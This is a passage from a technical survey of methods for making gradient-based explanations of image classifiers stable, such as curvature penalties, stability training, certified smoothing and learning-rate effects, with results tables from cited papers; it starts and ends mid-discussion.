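Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian of the logits and p the vector of probabilities. With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient norm of the logit difference. In the example with a probability of 0.99 and a gradient of norm 10, it is 0.0099 × 100 = 0.99, the same value that Bishop's noise analysis gave. The formula contains only first derivatives of the network. In a ReLU network, then, this curvature penalty is really a gradient penalty weighted by the model's uncertainty, and it can't detect a nearby kink.

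### Stability under random noise

Dombrowski and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of the three remedies. They added random noise to all 10,000 test images and measured the correlation between the explanations before and after. The table gives the results for gradient explanations when the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range.

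| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.75 | 0.32 | – |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.63 | 0.45 | – |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.61 | 0.34 | 504 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.60 | 0.61 | 59 |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty | 85.74 | 0.73 | 21 |
| Softplus, β = 10, weight decay | 88.84 | 0.49 | 92 |
| Softplus, β = 10, both | 88.24 | 0.73 | 18 |

The Hessian penalty accounted for most of the improvement in the correlation. Adding weight decay to it raised accuracy by 2.5 points but left the correlation at 0.73. With weight decay, a Hessian penalty 100 times stronger raised the correlation to 0.88 but lowered accuracy to 86.54 per cent. Increasing the penalty another hundredfold raised the correlation only to 0.90 and lowered accuracy to 82.72 per cent.

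Combining all three remedies also raised the correlation for integrated gradients from 0.53 to 0.82, and for layer-wise relevance propagation from 0.91 to 0.98. The high starting value for layer-wise relevance propagation is not necessarily a merit. Earlier work had found that some explanation methods give nearly the same output when the model's weights are randomised, and an explanation that doesn't depend on the model can easily be stable.

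The theory covers the worst possible change of a given size, but these experiments used random noise. For small random noise of variance σ², the average squared change in the gradient is σ²‖H‖², which the Hessian penalty minimises, so the test favours the penalty. An attacker would look for the direction of greatest curvature. In the extreme case where one of the 3,072 directions holds all the curvature, a step in that direction changes the gradient about 55 times as much as a typical random step of the same length.

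The test networks also had two max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. The gradient jumps whenever a different value becomes the largest, even with Softplus units. The Hessian penalty can't measure those jumps, and the smooth version of the bound doesn't cover them.

### Stability under deliberate attack

Wang and colleagues tested their eigenvalue penalty on CIFAR-10 by attacking the explanations. The penalty made several gradient-based explanations more stable than ordinary training did on nearly every measure, and about as stable as adversarial training did. A method that trains directly against worst-case changes in the explanation produced the most stable explanations, but it took longer and reduced accuracy.

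Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) ran a newer test in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. For each image, they searched for the small change that most changes the direction of the gradient explanation while keeping the outputs nearly constant. Their sensitivity score is 0 if the explanation keeps its direction and about 2 if it reverses. The table gives results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

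| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy (%) | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations after training | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |

Smoothing from the start therefore helps against deliberate changes too, at least for the convolutional network. The transformer was already fairly stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the method in the last row explicit curvature regularisation, but its formula is the squared gradient norm of the correct class's log-probability, as in double backpropagation. They explained log-probabilities instead of logits, and the curvature of a ReLU network's log-probabilities consists entirely of first derivatives, so it makes sense that a gradient penalty stabilised them.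 (Raising the learning rate had a similar effect without any penalty.)

Swapping the activations after training made the ResNet-50 explanations perfectly stable but reduced the network's accuracy to chance. This is a reason for caution about the remedy Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2019. They kept the ReLU network for predictions and computed explanations from a Softplus copy with β around 1, which largely recovered the original explanations of manipulated images. But these explanations describe the copy, so they are informative about the deployed network only if the two networks still behave alike.

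### CURE and low-curvature networks

Curvature penalties first attracted attention as a defence of predictions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, noticed that adversarial training made the loss much less curved around the data. To find out whether low curvature was the cause of the robustness or a by-product, they penalised it directly. Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of

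‖∇ₓ loss(x + h·z) − ∇ₓ loss(x)‖²

to the loss, where z is a unit vector built from the signs of the loss gradient and h is a small step.

CURE penalises curvature along one direction because only a few eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian were large. The loss gradient pointed roughly towards the most curved direction, with an average cosine of 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors. The finite step also lets CURE respond to nearby kinks, as in Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty.

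On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with CURE for 20 epochs raised its accuracy from 0.0 to 36.3 per cent under a 20-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. Adversarial training reached 43.7 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9 to 81.2 per cent with CURE and to 79.4 per cent with adversarial training. Low curvature accounts for much of the robustness that adversarial training produces, though apparently not all of it. On a larger network, a gradient-free attack was less successful than a gradient-based one, which is evidence against gradient masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not measure explanations.

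The Hessian norm is a flawed measure of stability because it depends on the function's scale. Multiplying a function by 0.1 divides its Hessian norm by ten but leaves a normalised heatmap just as changeable. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the Hessian's largest stretching factor by the norm of the gradient. This normalised curvature approximates how fast the gradient changes relative to its size.

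The network's design lowers its curvature. Each linear layer is rescaled so that it never makes a vector longer, and each batch normalisation layer has a cap on how much it can stretch a vector. The activation is Softplus minus log(2)/β, with a separate trainable β in each layer. Training penalises large values of β and of the caps. This penalty uses no data, and it lowers an upper bound on curvature that holds at every input, including those far from the data.

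The subtraction keeps the activation at 0 for an input of 0. Ordinary Softplus gives log(2)/β for that input, and a chain of n Softplus units gives log(n + 1)/β. This accumulating shift may be one reason swapping the activations after training damaged the ResNet-50 so badly.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The norms and curvatures are averages over test images and refer to the loss.

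| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 |

The low-curvature design cut the curvature to about a quarter, but the gradient became slightly larger. Softplus with weight decay, two of the remedies from 2020, did just as well without the extra training time. The gradient penalty also lowered the curvature. Srinivas and colleagues explain that the Hessian of the loss contains one term built from the logits' gradients and another built from the logits' second derivatives. The gradient penalty shrinks the first term and the low-curvature design shrinks the second,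 so using both gave the lowest curvature.

Multiplying normalised curvature by distance gives a rough limit on the relative change of the gradient. A step of length 0.01 could change the standard network's gradient by 2.7 times the gradient's length, but the combined network's by only a quarter. In tests with random noise, low-curvature networks had gradients about ten times as stable.

Low curvature alone barely protected the predictions. Under attacks of length 0.1, accuracy was 37.6 per cent for the standard network, 39.7 per cent for the low-curvature design, 61.1 per cent for the gradient penalty and 63.4 per cent for the two combined. A steep, straight function has a stable gradient, but a small change in its input still changes its output a lot.

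### The gradient's value and its rate of change

A curvature penalty limits how fast the gradient changes but does not determine its value. In the toy model with output a·x1 + b·x2, the Hessian is zero for every b, so the penalty is always zero and b stays at 0.8. Any other value of b would give an equally stable explanation. Of the three remedies from 2020, only weight decay changes b.

Curvature control therefore protects against input manipulation but not, by itself, against model manipulation, which changes a model's weights to alter its explanations but not its predictions on real data. For example, Anders and colleagues altered a lending model to hide its use of gender. The altered model's score, before the final sigmoid, is a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is the same misleading list of weights for every applicant, and adding noise to an application would not change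 the explanation. The table compares the two versions of the model for the man with a scaled income of 0.5, taking approval as the correct answer. Both versions give him a loan probability of 0.72.

| Quantity | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian norm of the score | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient norm of the score | 0.91 | 1,077 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue of the loss | 0.16 | about 233,000 |

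The altered model passes any curvature test on its score but stands out in a curvature test on its loss. The sigmoid makes the loss curved, and the huge weights carry the score across the sigmoid's bend within a tiny distance. The loss test is therefore detecting the size of the gradient, which a plain norm would also reveal. A manipulator who doesn't need large weights can avoid detection by both the loss test and the gradient norm. In the two-pixel example, changing the gradient from (4, 0) to (0, 4) moves the whole explanation from one pixel to the other, yet the gradient norm, the curvature of the score and the curvature of the loss all stay the same.

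Limiting a model's curvature restricts manipulation somewhat when the data manifold is curved. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and a manipulator wants to add a perpendicular gradient of length c at every point without changing any output on the circle. The added function must be constant along the circle while its gradient turns to stay perpendicular, which requires a second derivative of size c in the direction tangent to the circle. If the Hessian norms of the original and altered models are both at most H*, their perpendicular gradients can differ by at most 2H*. On a circle of radius R the limit is 2H*·R, so it weakens as the data become flatter and disappears when they are flat, as in the lending example.

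## Training explanations to stay stable under small input changes

A curvature penalty makes input manipulation harder by limiting how fast the gradient can change. Stability training works on the explanation directly. At each step, it searches for a nearby input with a very different explanation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

Researchers developed this training in response to attacks on explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed images in many small steps, each moving the explanation further from the original, and kept only results with the same predicted class. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, and another moves the centre of the explanation heatmap. On ImageNet, one barely visible change moved the explanation for a truck to a cloud above it. The targeted attack by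 Dombrowski and colleagues could make the explanation resemble a picture of a written sentence.

### Robust attribution regularization

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proposed an early defence. They worked with integrated gradients, which Ghorbani and colleagues had found harder to attack than plain gradients. Their objective, IG-NORM, is

loss(x) + λ · max ‖IG(x → x′)‖₁,

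where the maximum runs over all inputs x′ that differ from x by at most ε in each pixel. IG(x → x′) is the integrated gradients of the loss, with x as the baseline and x′ as the input, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries.

This term approximates the change in the heatmap that a user sees. The match would be exact if the heatmap for x′ integrated the gradient from a black image to x and then on to x′, because it would then differ from the heatmap for x by IG(x → x′). Ordinary heatmaps instead integrate along a straight line from the black image to x′. They also often explain a logit instead of the loss, and adding the same function to every logit can change such a heatmap without changing the training term.

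Computing the maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so training alternates between two steps:

1. **Attack step.** With the weights fixed, move x′ in small steps that increase the attribution term, and pull it back whenever a pixel leaves the allowed range.
2. **Weight step.** With x′ fixed, update the weights to reduce the whole objective.

Both steps differentiate a sum of gradients, so they need second derivatives. Chen and colleagues found this hard to optimise, and training was very unstable for deeper networks. When training on MNIST stopped, the ordinary loss was about 1 but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20.

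### How the choice of norm changes the objective

The entries of integrated gradients add up to the change in the function, which here is loss(x′) − loss(x). Replacing the norm with this plain sum and setting λ = 1 gives

loss(x) + max (loss(x′) − loss(x)) = max loss(x′),

which is adversarial training. Chen and colleagues regard the sum as a weak measure because its entries can cancel. If moving to x′ raises the loss by 5 through one pixel and lowers it by 5 through another, the sum is 0 but the norm is 10.

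Double backpropagation is another special case. Limiting the Euclidean length of the change to ε, squaring the norm and replacing the average gradient along the line with the gradient at x turns the term into λε²‖∇ₓ loss‖².

The full objective constrains the off-manifold gradient better than double backpropagation does. In the toy model with output a·x1 + b·x2, double backpropagation puts no pressure on b once a = 1. Using half the squared error as the loss, the attribution term at that point is

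λ · (ε²/2) · (1 + |b|)²,

which still pulls b towards zero. It doesn't vanish because the loss at x′ is positive even when the network fits x perfectly. Adversarial training has the same effect here. Chen and colleagues proved that the norm and the sum give the same objective for a broad class of linear classifiers.

Limiting how much each pixel can change still leaves part of the explanation undetermined. In the two-pixel example, where the pixels are always equal, the gradients (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all have absolute values that add up to 4, so for a linear classifier the objective is the same for all three, although they assign importance to different pixels. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the change instead, the objective favours (2, 2), as an ordinary norm penalty does.

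### Measured stability

Chen and colleagues measured stability in two ways. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that remain in the top k after the attack. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of all feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so it is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, if the order changes from A, B, C to A, C, B, two pairs keep their order and one swaps, so the correlation is 1/3.

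The table gives results for small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST, k = 100) and photographs of flowers (k = 1,000). IG-SUM-NORM is a variant that adds the attribution term to adversarial training.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Top-k overlap (%) | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, ordinary | 90.9 | 39.0 | 0.46 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 85.7 | 46.1 | 0.63 |
| Clothing, IG-NORM | 85.1 | 59.2 | 0.62 |
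| Clothing, IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4 | 72.1 | 0.67 |
| Flowers, ordinary | 86.8 | 8.1 | 0.50 |
| Flowers, adversarial | 83.8 | 55.9 | 0.78 |
| Flowers, IG-NORM | 85.3 | 64.7 | 0.76 |
| Flowers, IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4 | 66.3 | 0.80 |

Adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement on the flowers. The attribution term raised the overlap further, but IG-NORM had a slightly lower Kendall correlation than adversarial training on both datasets. The accuracy differences on the flowers are uncertain because the test set has only 136 images, and the largest drop, 4.4 percentage points, is six images.

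### What later methods keep stable

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, trained the gradient to resemble the image. Let g(x) be the input gradient of the correct class's logit. By the triangle inequality,

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x′) − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖x′ − x‖.

If the gradient is close to the image at every nearby input, it can't change much between those inputs. In practice, training maximises the cosine similarity between the gradient and the image, which controls the gradient's direction but not its length. It also pushes the gradient of the strongest wrong class away from the image.

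The table compares this method with ordinary and adversarial training. SVHN contains house numbers and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

| Dataset | Overlap (%): ordinary | Adversarial | Alignment | Accuracy (%): ordinary | Adversarial | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3 | 69.0 | 92.9 | 95.3 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| SVHN | 60.4 | 39.7 | 61.4 | 95.7 | 92.8 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | 68.7 | 86.1 | 92.0 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
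| Flowers | 38.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 | 93.9 | 92.6 | 93.2 |

Alignment training made explanations much more stable on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. On SVHN it barely improved on ordinary training, and on the flower dataset it was no better than adversarial training. The adversarially trained flower network also had a higher overlap than any network in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The setups probably differ, since the ordinary network was also much more accurate than theirs, but the result suggests that well-tuned adversarial training is a strong alternative to adding a special attribution term.

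Alignment training also assumes that the explanation should resemble the image. In the two-pixel example, the image is a multiple of (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the gradient (2, 2) but only 0.71 with (4, 0). The method therefore favours the equal split only because the pixels are equally bright. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) raises the related objection that a pixel with value zero adds nothing to the inner product with the gradient, however large its gradient entry.

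Ivankay and colleagues compare the two explanations directly, by minimising

loss(x) + λ · max (1 − r)/2,

where r is the Pearson correlation between the integrated gradients for x and x′, both computed from a black image. They use it as a substitute for Kendall's correlation and top-k overlap, which jump when two features swap places and so give training no usable gradient. The developer can also supply a target explanation in place of the one for x. They report that their methods outperformed earlier ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and performed comparably on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet.

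Wang and Kong use cosine similarity instead, because it is mathematically linked to Kendall's correlation (*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, 2023). Both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation ignore the overall size of the scores. Neither penalizes b when applied to the toy model's gradient, because that gradient is the same at every input.

Wang and colleagues, whose curvature penalty makes the gradient smoother, also tested averaging the gradient over randomly altered copies of the input. This made explanations more stable on most measures than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially on ImageNet. Unlike stability training, averaging doesn't change the network, but it leaves some of the network's local behaviour out of the explanation.

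Some explanations of transformers use attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues showed that methods for stabilising gradients often do not stabilise these weights and can make them less stable. In their theory, the weights can shift further when a layer can concentrate its attention on a few parts of the input. Softmax forces the weights to add up to one, and replacing it with an unnormalised form of attention allowed the stability gains to carry over to the attention weights.

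### How strong the tests are

A failed attack does not show that an explanation is stable, because the attack may have been weak. Ivankay and colleagues found that the measured stability of ReLU networks depends heavily on β, the sharpness of the Softplus function that the attacker uses to obtain second derivatives. A poor choice of β could therefore make an unstable explanation look stable.

A stronger test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and targets it directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran this test on two forms of smoothing, lowering β and averaging over noisy copies of the input. The smoothed explanations were still substantially harder to manipulate than the original ones.

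Testing stability with random input changes is much weaker. Max-sensitivity scales each explanation to length 1 and takes the largest change in it across a set of random input changes. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) used 50 random changes. *FRInGe* (2026) used 10, divided each change in the explanation by the size of the input change, and states that the result is not a worst-case bound.

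In the earlier extreme case, where one of 3,072 input directions holds all the curvature, the best of 10 random changes typically has about 3 per cent of its length in that direction, and the best of 50 has about 5 per cent.

### Certified stability

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given distance can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. The training methods described so far don't provide one, as *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* points out, because they train only against the input changes their attacks find.

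Interval bound propagation, which certified R4 uses for marked features, can certify the gradient itself, but only in small networks.

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses smoothing instead. A simple version of such an argument averages the explanation over all points in a ball of radius R around the input. When the input moves by a distance r, the old and new balls still overlap, and the shared points contribute equally to both averages. If no single explanation is longer than M, the average can change by at most

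2M · (1 − share of the ball that overlaps).

This argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it holds for a network of any size. But in high dimensions, two balls overlap very little unless they are extremely close. With 3,072 input features, limiting the change to a tenth of M requires R to be about 440 times r. For a change of length 0.1, the ball would have a radius of 44, while a CIFAR-10 image with entries around 1 in size has a length of about 55. A finer argument may allow a smaller ball, but the certificate would still describe an average over many altered images, not the explanation at the original image.

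### Do the usual measures exaggerate fragility?

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried randomly changing pixel values by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, yet the overall shape of the heatmaps hardly changed.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argued that top-k overlap treats harmless local shifts as serious changes. If all the important pixels lie in one column and the explanation moves one column to the right, the overlap falls to zero, although a person would see almost the same picture. They proposed LENS, a measure that counts a pixel as preserved if it lies within w pixels of one in the other top-k set. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues left a top-k overlap of about 40 per cent, but one version of LENS with w = 1 was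 above 90 per cent.

The objection is sound, but a large window can inflate the score. With w = 3, each important pixel covers a 7 × 7 square. On a 227 × 227 image, the squares around 1,000 randomly scattered pixels cover about 61 per cent of the image, so two unrelated sets would score about 0.61. Kamath and colleagues report 0.71 for integrated gradients on ImageNet after random changes, where the top-k overlap was 0.26, against about 0.02 for unrelated sets. Important pixels usually cluster, which reduces the area their squares cover and probably lowers the chance level for LENS, but a score of 0.71 is still weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

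Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, and classified 70 per cent of the answers as agreeing with LENS and 30 per cent as agreeing with top-k overlap. The classification favoured LENS because it counted an answer for LENS if the person found the two explanations the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the altered one. An answer counted for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original explanation.

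It is also unclear how far a determined attacker could lower a LENS score. When Kamath and colleagues rebuilt the attack to target LENS, it became less effective, even when they measured the result with LENS. They concluded that attacks on such measures may need fundamentally different ideas.

Their ImageNet results also weaken the case for adversarial training as a general remedy. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one under random changes. Adversarial training lowered the top-k overlap from 0.38 to 0.17 for plain gradients and from 0.26 to 0.19 for integrated gradients, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.24 for layer-wise relevance propagation. With LENS, integrated gradients were about equally stable in both networks.

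In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection, that the usual measures mix up the stability of the explanation method with that of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues had made a similar point about their own attack. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, so a large difference between the two gradients means that the network itself behaves differently at the two images.

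To separate the two, Kiourti and colleagues compared explanations only for similar images that have similar logits for the predicted class. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and poorly trained networks, while an older measure did not. But they allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, so the network may still treat the images quite differently. If the other logits stay the same, a difference of 5 changes the odds of the predicted class against any other by a factor of about 150. The objection also matters less for stability training, whose purpose is to change the network.

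### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

Stability training compares a model's explanations for nearby inputs. The objective does not compare those explanations with what the model relies on unless the developer supplies correct target explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robust attribution need not be correct, but they argue that nobody can trust a model whose attributions are brittle.

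For example, the output of the earlier two-unit step network depends only on x2, yet the gradient score for x2 is zero at x2 = 1. Interval bounds certify that the score stays zero for every input change of up to 0.5.

A correct explanation may also have to change abruptly. Suppose a lender scores a couple by the larger of their two incomes, which are 0.50 and 0.49. The gradient gives all the importance to the first income. If the second rises to 0.51, it gets all the importance, because the score now depends on it instead. Stability training would push the model towards a smoother rule that uses both incomes. The new model's explanation could be both stable and correct, but the lender would be using a different rule.

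Kiourti and colleagues found signs of a conflict between stability and accuracy in existing explanation methods. They measured accuracy as fidelity, the correlation between the total score of a set of pixels and the drop in the output when those pixels are replaced. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input was the second most stable method they tested but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity.

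Explanation methods can also each be stable and still disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Making each method more stable would not resolve the disagreement, because the methods define importance differently.

Model manipulation exploits the same weakness. The altered lending model's gradient explanation is the same for every applicant, so it would score as perfectly stable under correlation or cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues' attribution term would be large for that model because its weights are huge. But when ε limits the change in each pixel, even that term can't detect a switch from (4, 0) to (0, 4) in the two-pixel example.

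## What the methods cost in accuracy and computation

Gradient penalties, smooth activations and stability training are hard to compare on accuracy and computation, because most researchers tested their own method on their own networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues made a fairer comparison on Imagenette by training the same two networks in seven ways and testing all the gradient explanations with the same attack.

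### Seven ways of training compared

Their sensitivity score for an input x is

max ( ‖e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x′)/‖e(x′)‖‖ − γ·‖l − l′‖ ),

where the maximum runs over altered inputs x′ at a distance of at most 1 from x. Here e is the explanation, and l and l′ are the log-probabilities for x and x′. The first term equals 2·sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the two explanations. A score of 0.61 means a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 a turn of about 6 degrees. The changes are tiny, since a standardised 224 × 224 colour image has a length of about 388.

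The second term discourages changes that alter the prediction, but with γ at 0.0001, a shift of 5 in the log-probabilities lowers the score by only 0.0005. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from real changes in the model's predictions.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Extra work per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
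| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 | None |
| Gradient penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 | Second backward pass |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 | One-step attack |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 | 0.30 | 66 | 0.10 | Search for worse weights |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 | None |
| Smooth activations after training | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 | None |
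| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 | None |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. The gradient penalty, which Mehrpanah and colleagues call explicit curvature regularisation, gave the highest accuracy on both networks but made training about four times slower. A large learning rate gave almost the same accuracy without extra computation.

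The comparison favours both of these methods because the ordinary ResNet-50 is a weak baseline. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.005, a hundredth of the large one, and used no weight decay for any network. It reached only 77 per cent accuracy on ten classes, while the same design reaches 76 per cent on all 1,000 ImageNet classes when trained on the full dataset. Almost any regularisation could greatly improve a network that generalises so poorly. They also stopped each run at a set training loss, so the accuracies are not the best that each method can reach.

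Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 used attacks with a size limit of 0.0001. Even if that limit applies to each standardised pixel separately, it is about 700 times smaller than the usual limit for ImageNet, so the table gives little evidence about adversarial training at normal strength.

The ranking also changed with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty raised a ResNet-18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.57. The large learning rate lowered it to 0.24, and adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, the penalty and the large learning rate both helped a ResNet-34 but made little difference to a small transformer.

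### Why a large learning rate can shrink the input gradient

Suppose the loss is ½h·w² for a single weight w. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so the magnitude of w grows without limit if h is greater than 2/η. Gradient descent with a large learning rate can therefore settle only where the loss has low curvature with respect to the weights. For a network with squared-error loss, earlier work derives from this a limit of 2/η on the average squared norm of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights.

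Input derivatives come in because each first-layer weight multiplies an input. The two kinds of derivative obey an inequality of the form

κ(x) · ‖input gradient‖² ≤ ‖weight gradient‖²,

where κ(x) is a sum with one term per layer. The first layer's term is ‖x‖²/‖W₁‖², with W₁ the first-layer weights. Together the two results limit the squared input gradient to roughly 2/(η·κ), so a larger learning rate tightens the limit as long as κ does not fall.

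Mehrpanah and colleagues have to assume that it does not. They checked this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where κ rose with the learning rate. They also assume a smooth loss, a constant learning rate and training close to convergence. Their result describes an average trend under plain stochastic gradient descent and may fail for optimisers such as Adam. In practice, very large learning rates made the explanations less stable again.

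The assumption about κ matters most for directions without data. In the toy model with output a·x1 + b·x2, where x2 is always 0, the derivatives with respect to the weights are (x1, 0) for any b. When b is large, the inequality holds only because κ is small. b stays at 0.8 at every learning rate that trains the weight a successfully.

With a second layer, a large learning rate can either raise or lower the off-manifold gradient. Suppose the output is c·(a·x1 + b·x2), with b = 0.8, and the loss is half the squared error. Every solution with c·a = 1 fits the data, and the curvature of the loss there is c² + a². A learning rate just below 1 is stable only if a and c are both close to 1 in size, so the off-manifold derivative c·b is about 0.8. A small learning rate could instead stop at c = 2, where the derivative is 1.6, or at c = 0.5, where it is 0.4.

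Transformer training becomes unstable when all the weights share one large learning rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this instability to the final classification layer, so they give that layer a tenth of the learning rate of the other layers.

### Attention-based explanations

The gains did not extend to explanations built from attention weights. These explanations are easier to shift when a layer can concentrate its attention weights on a few parts of the image. Large learning rates allow more concentration because they increase the matrices that produce the weights.

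Entropy measures how evenly the attention weights are spread, and its maximum in the Imagenette transformer was 5.27. The large learning rate lowered the average entropy from 5.26 to 5.03. It also raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, from 0.12 to 0.35, while the gradient penalty raised it to 0.30. But the ordinary network's explanations were stable partly because its attention was almost uniform, so they barely distinguished one part of the image from another.

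Without the softmax normalisation, the large learning rate lowered rollout's sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17. This worked with only one activation function, and it reduced the stability of an explanation that combines attention with gradients. Changing the attention mechanism also prevents developers from reusing pretrained weights.

### Accuracy and computation on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a gradient penalty at a much larger scale, though to make predictions robust rather than explanations stable. They started from a pretrained Swin transformer and trained it on ImageNet for 100 epochs, penalising the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, for three limits on how much the attack can change each pixel.

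| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty took 63 per cent of the time of adversarial training, and accuracy under attack was within about a point of adversarial training's for the two smaller attack limits. Both methods reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 6 to 7 points. A stronger penalty gained another 0.9 points under the largest attacks but lost 1.5 points on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 77.7 per cent with the penalty, 69.8 per cent with adversarial training and 89.4 per cent with ordinary training.

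At the data points, the penalty flattened the loss as much as adversarial training did. Both methods reduced the average norm of the loss gradient from 28.7 to 0.31 and the normalised curvature from about 10,000 to about 2. But as the images moved in the direction of an attack, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. This faster rise is a likely reason for its lower accuracy under larger attacks, since the penalty acts only at unaltered images.

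The penalty depends heavily on smooth activations, as the earlier ResNet-50 comparison showed. The ReLU version reached 16.9 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 6.8 per cent under attack, while the smooth GELU version reached 60.3 and 30.0 per cent. Adversarial training gave about 59 per cent on unaltered images with either activation, and 31.6 and 32.6 per cent under attack.

The ReLU networks on Imagenette did well with a gradient penalty, probably because its effect was much weaker there. Those networks did not have to withstand adversarial attacks. On ImageNet, a penalty strong enough to protect against such attacks also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very small initial learning rate, or accuracy collapsed even in smooth networks. A developer may therefore be unable to combine a strong penalty with the large learning rate that worked on Imagenette.

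Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried constraining only the gradient's direction, by training the gradient of a class's logit to follow the edges in the image. Accuracy was 76.8 per cent on unaltered images and 35.0 per cent under attack. This method reduced accuracy on unaltered images more than the norm penalty did and gave less robustness. When they instead trained the gradient's absolute values to match the edges, the network satisfied this constraint without becoming robust, because its gradient matched the edges in size but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel.

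The next table puts these running times beside those from earlier sections, as multiples of ordinary training time.

| Method | Training time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate or smooth activations | About 1 | Mehrpanah and colleagues |
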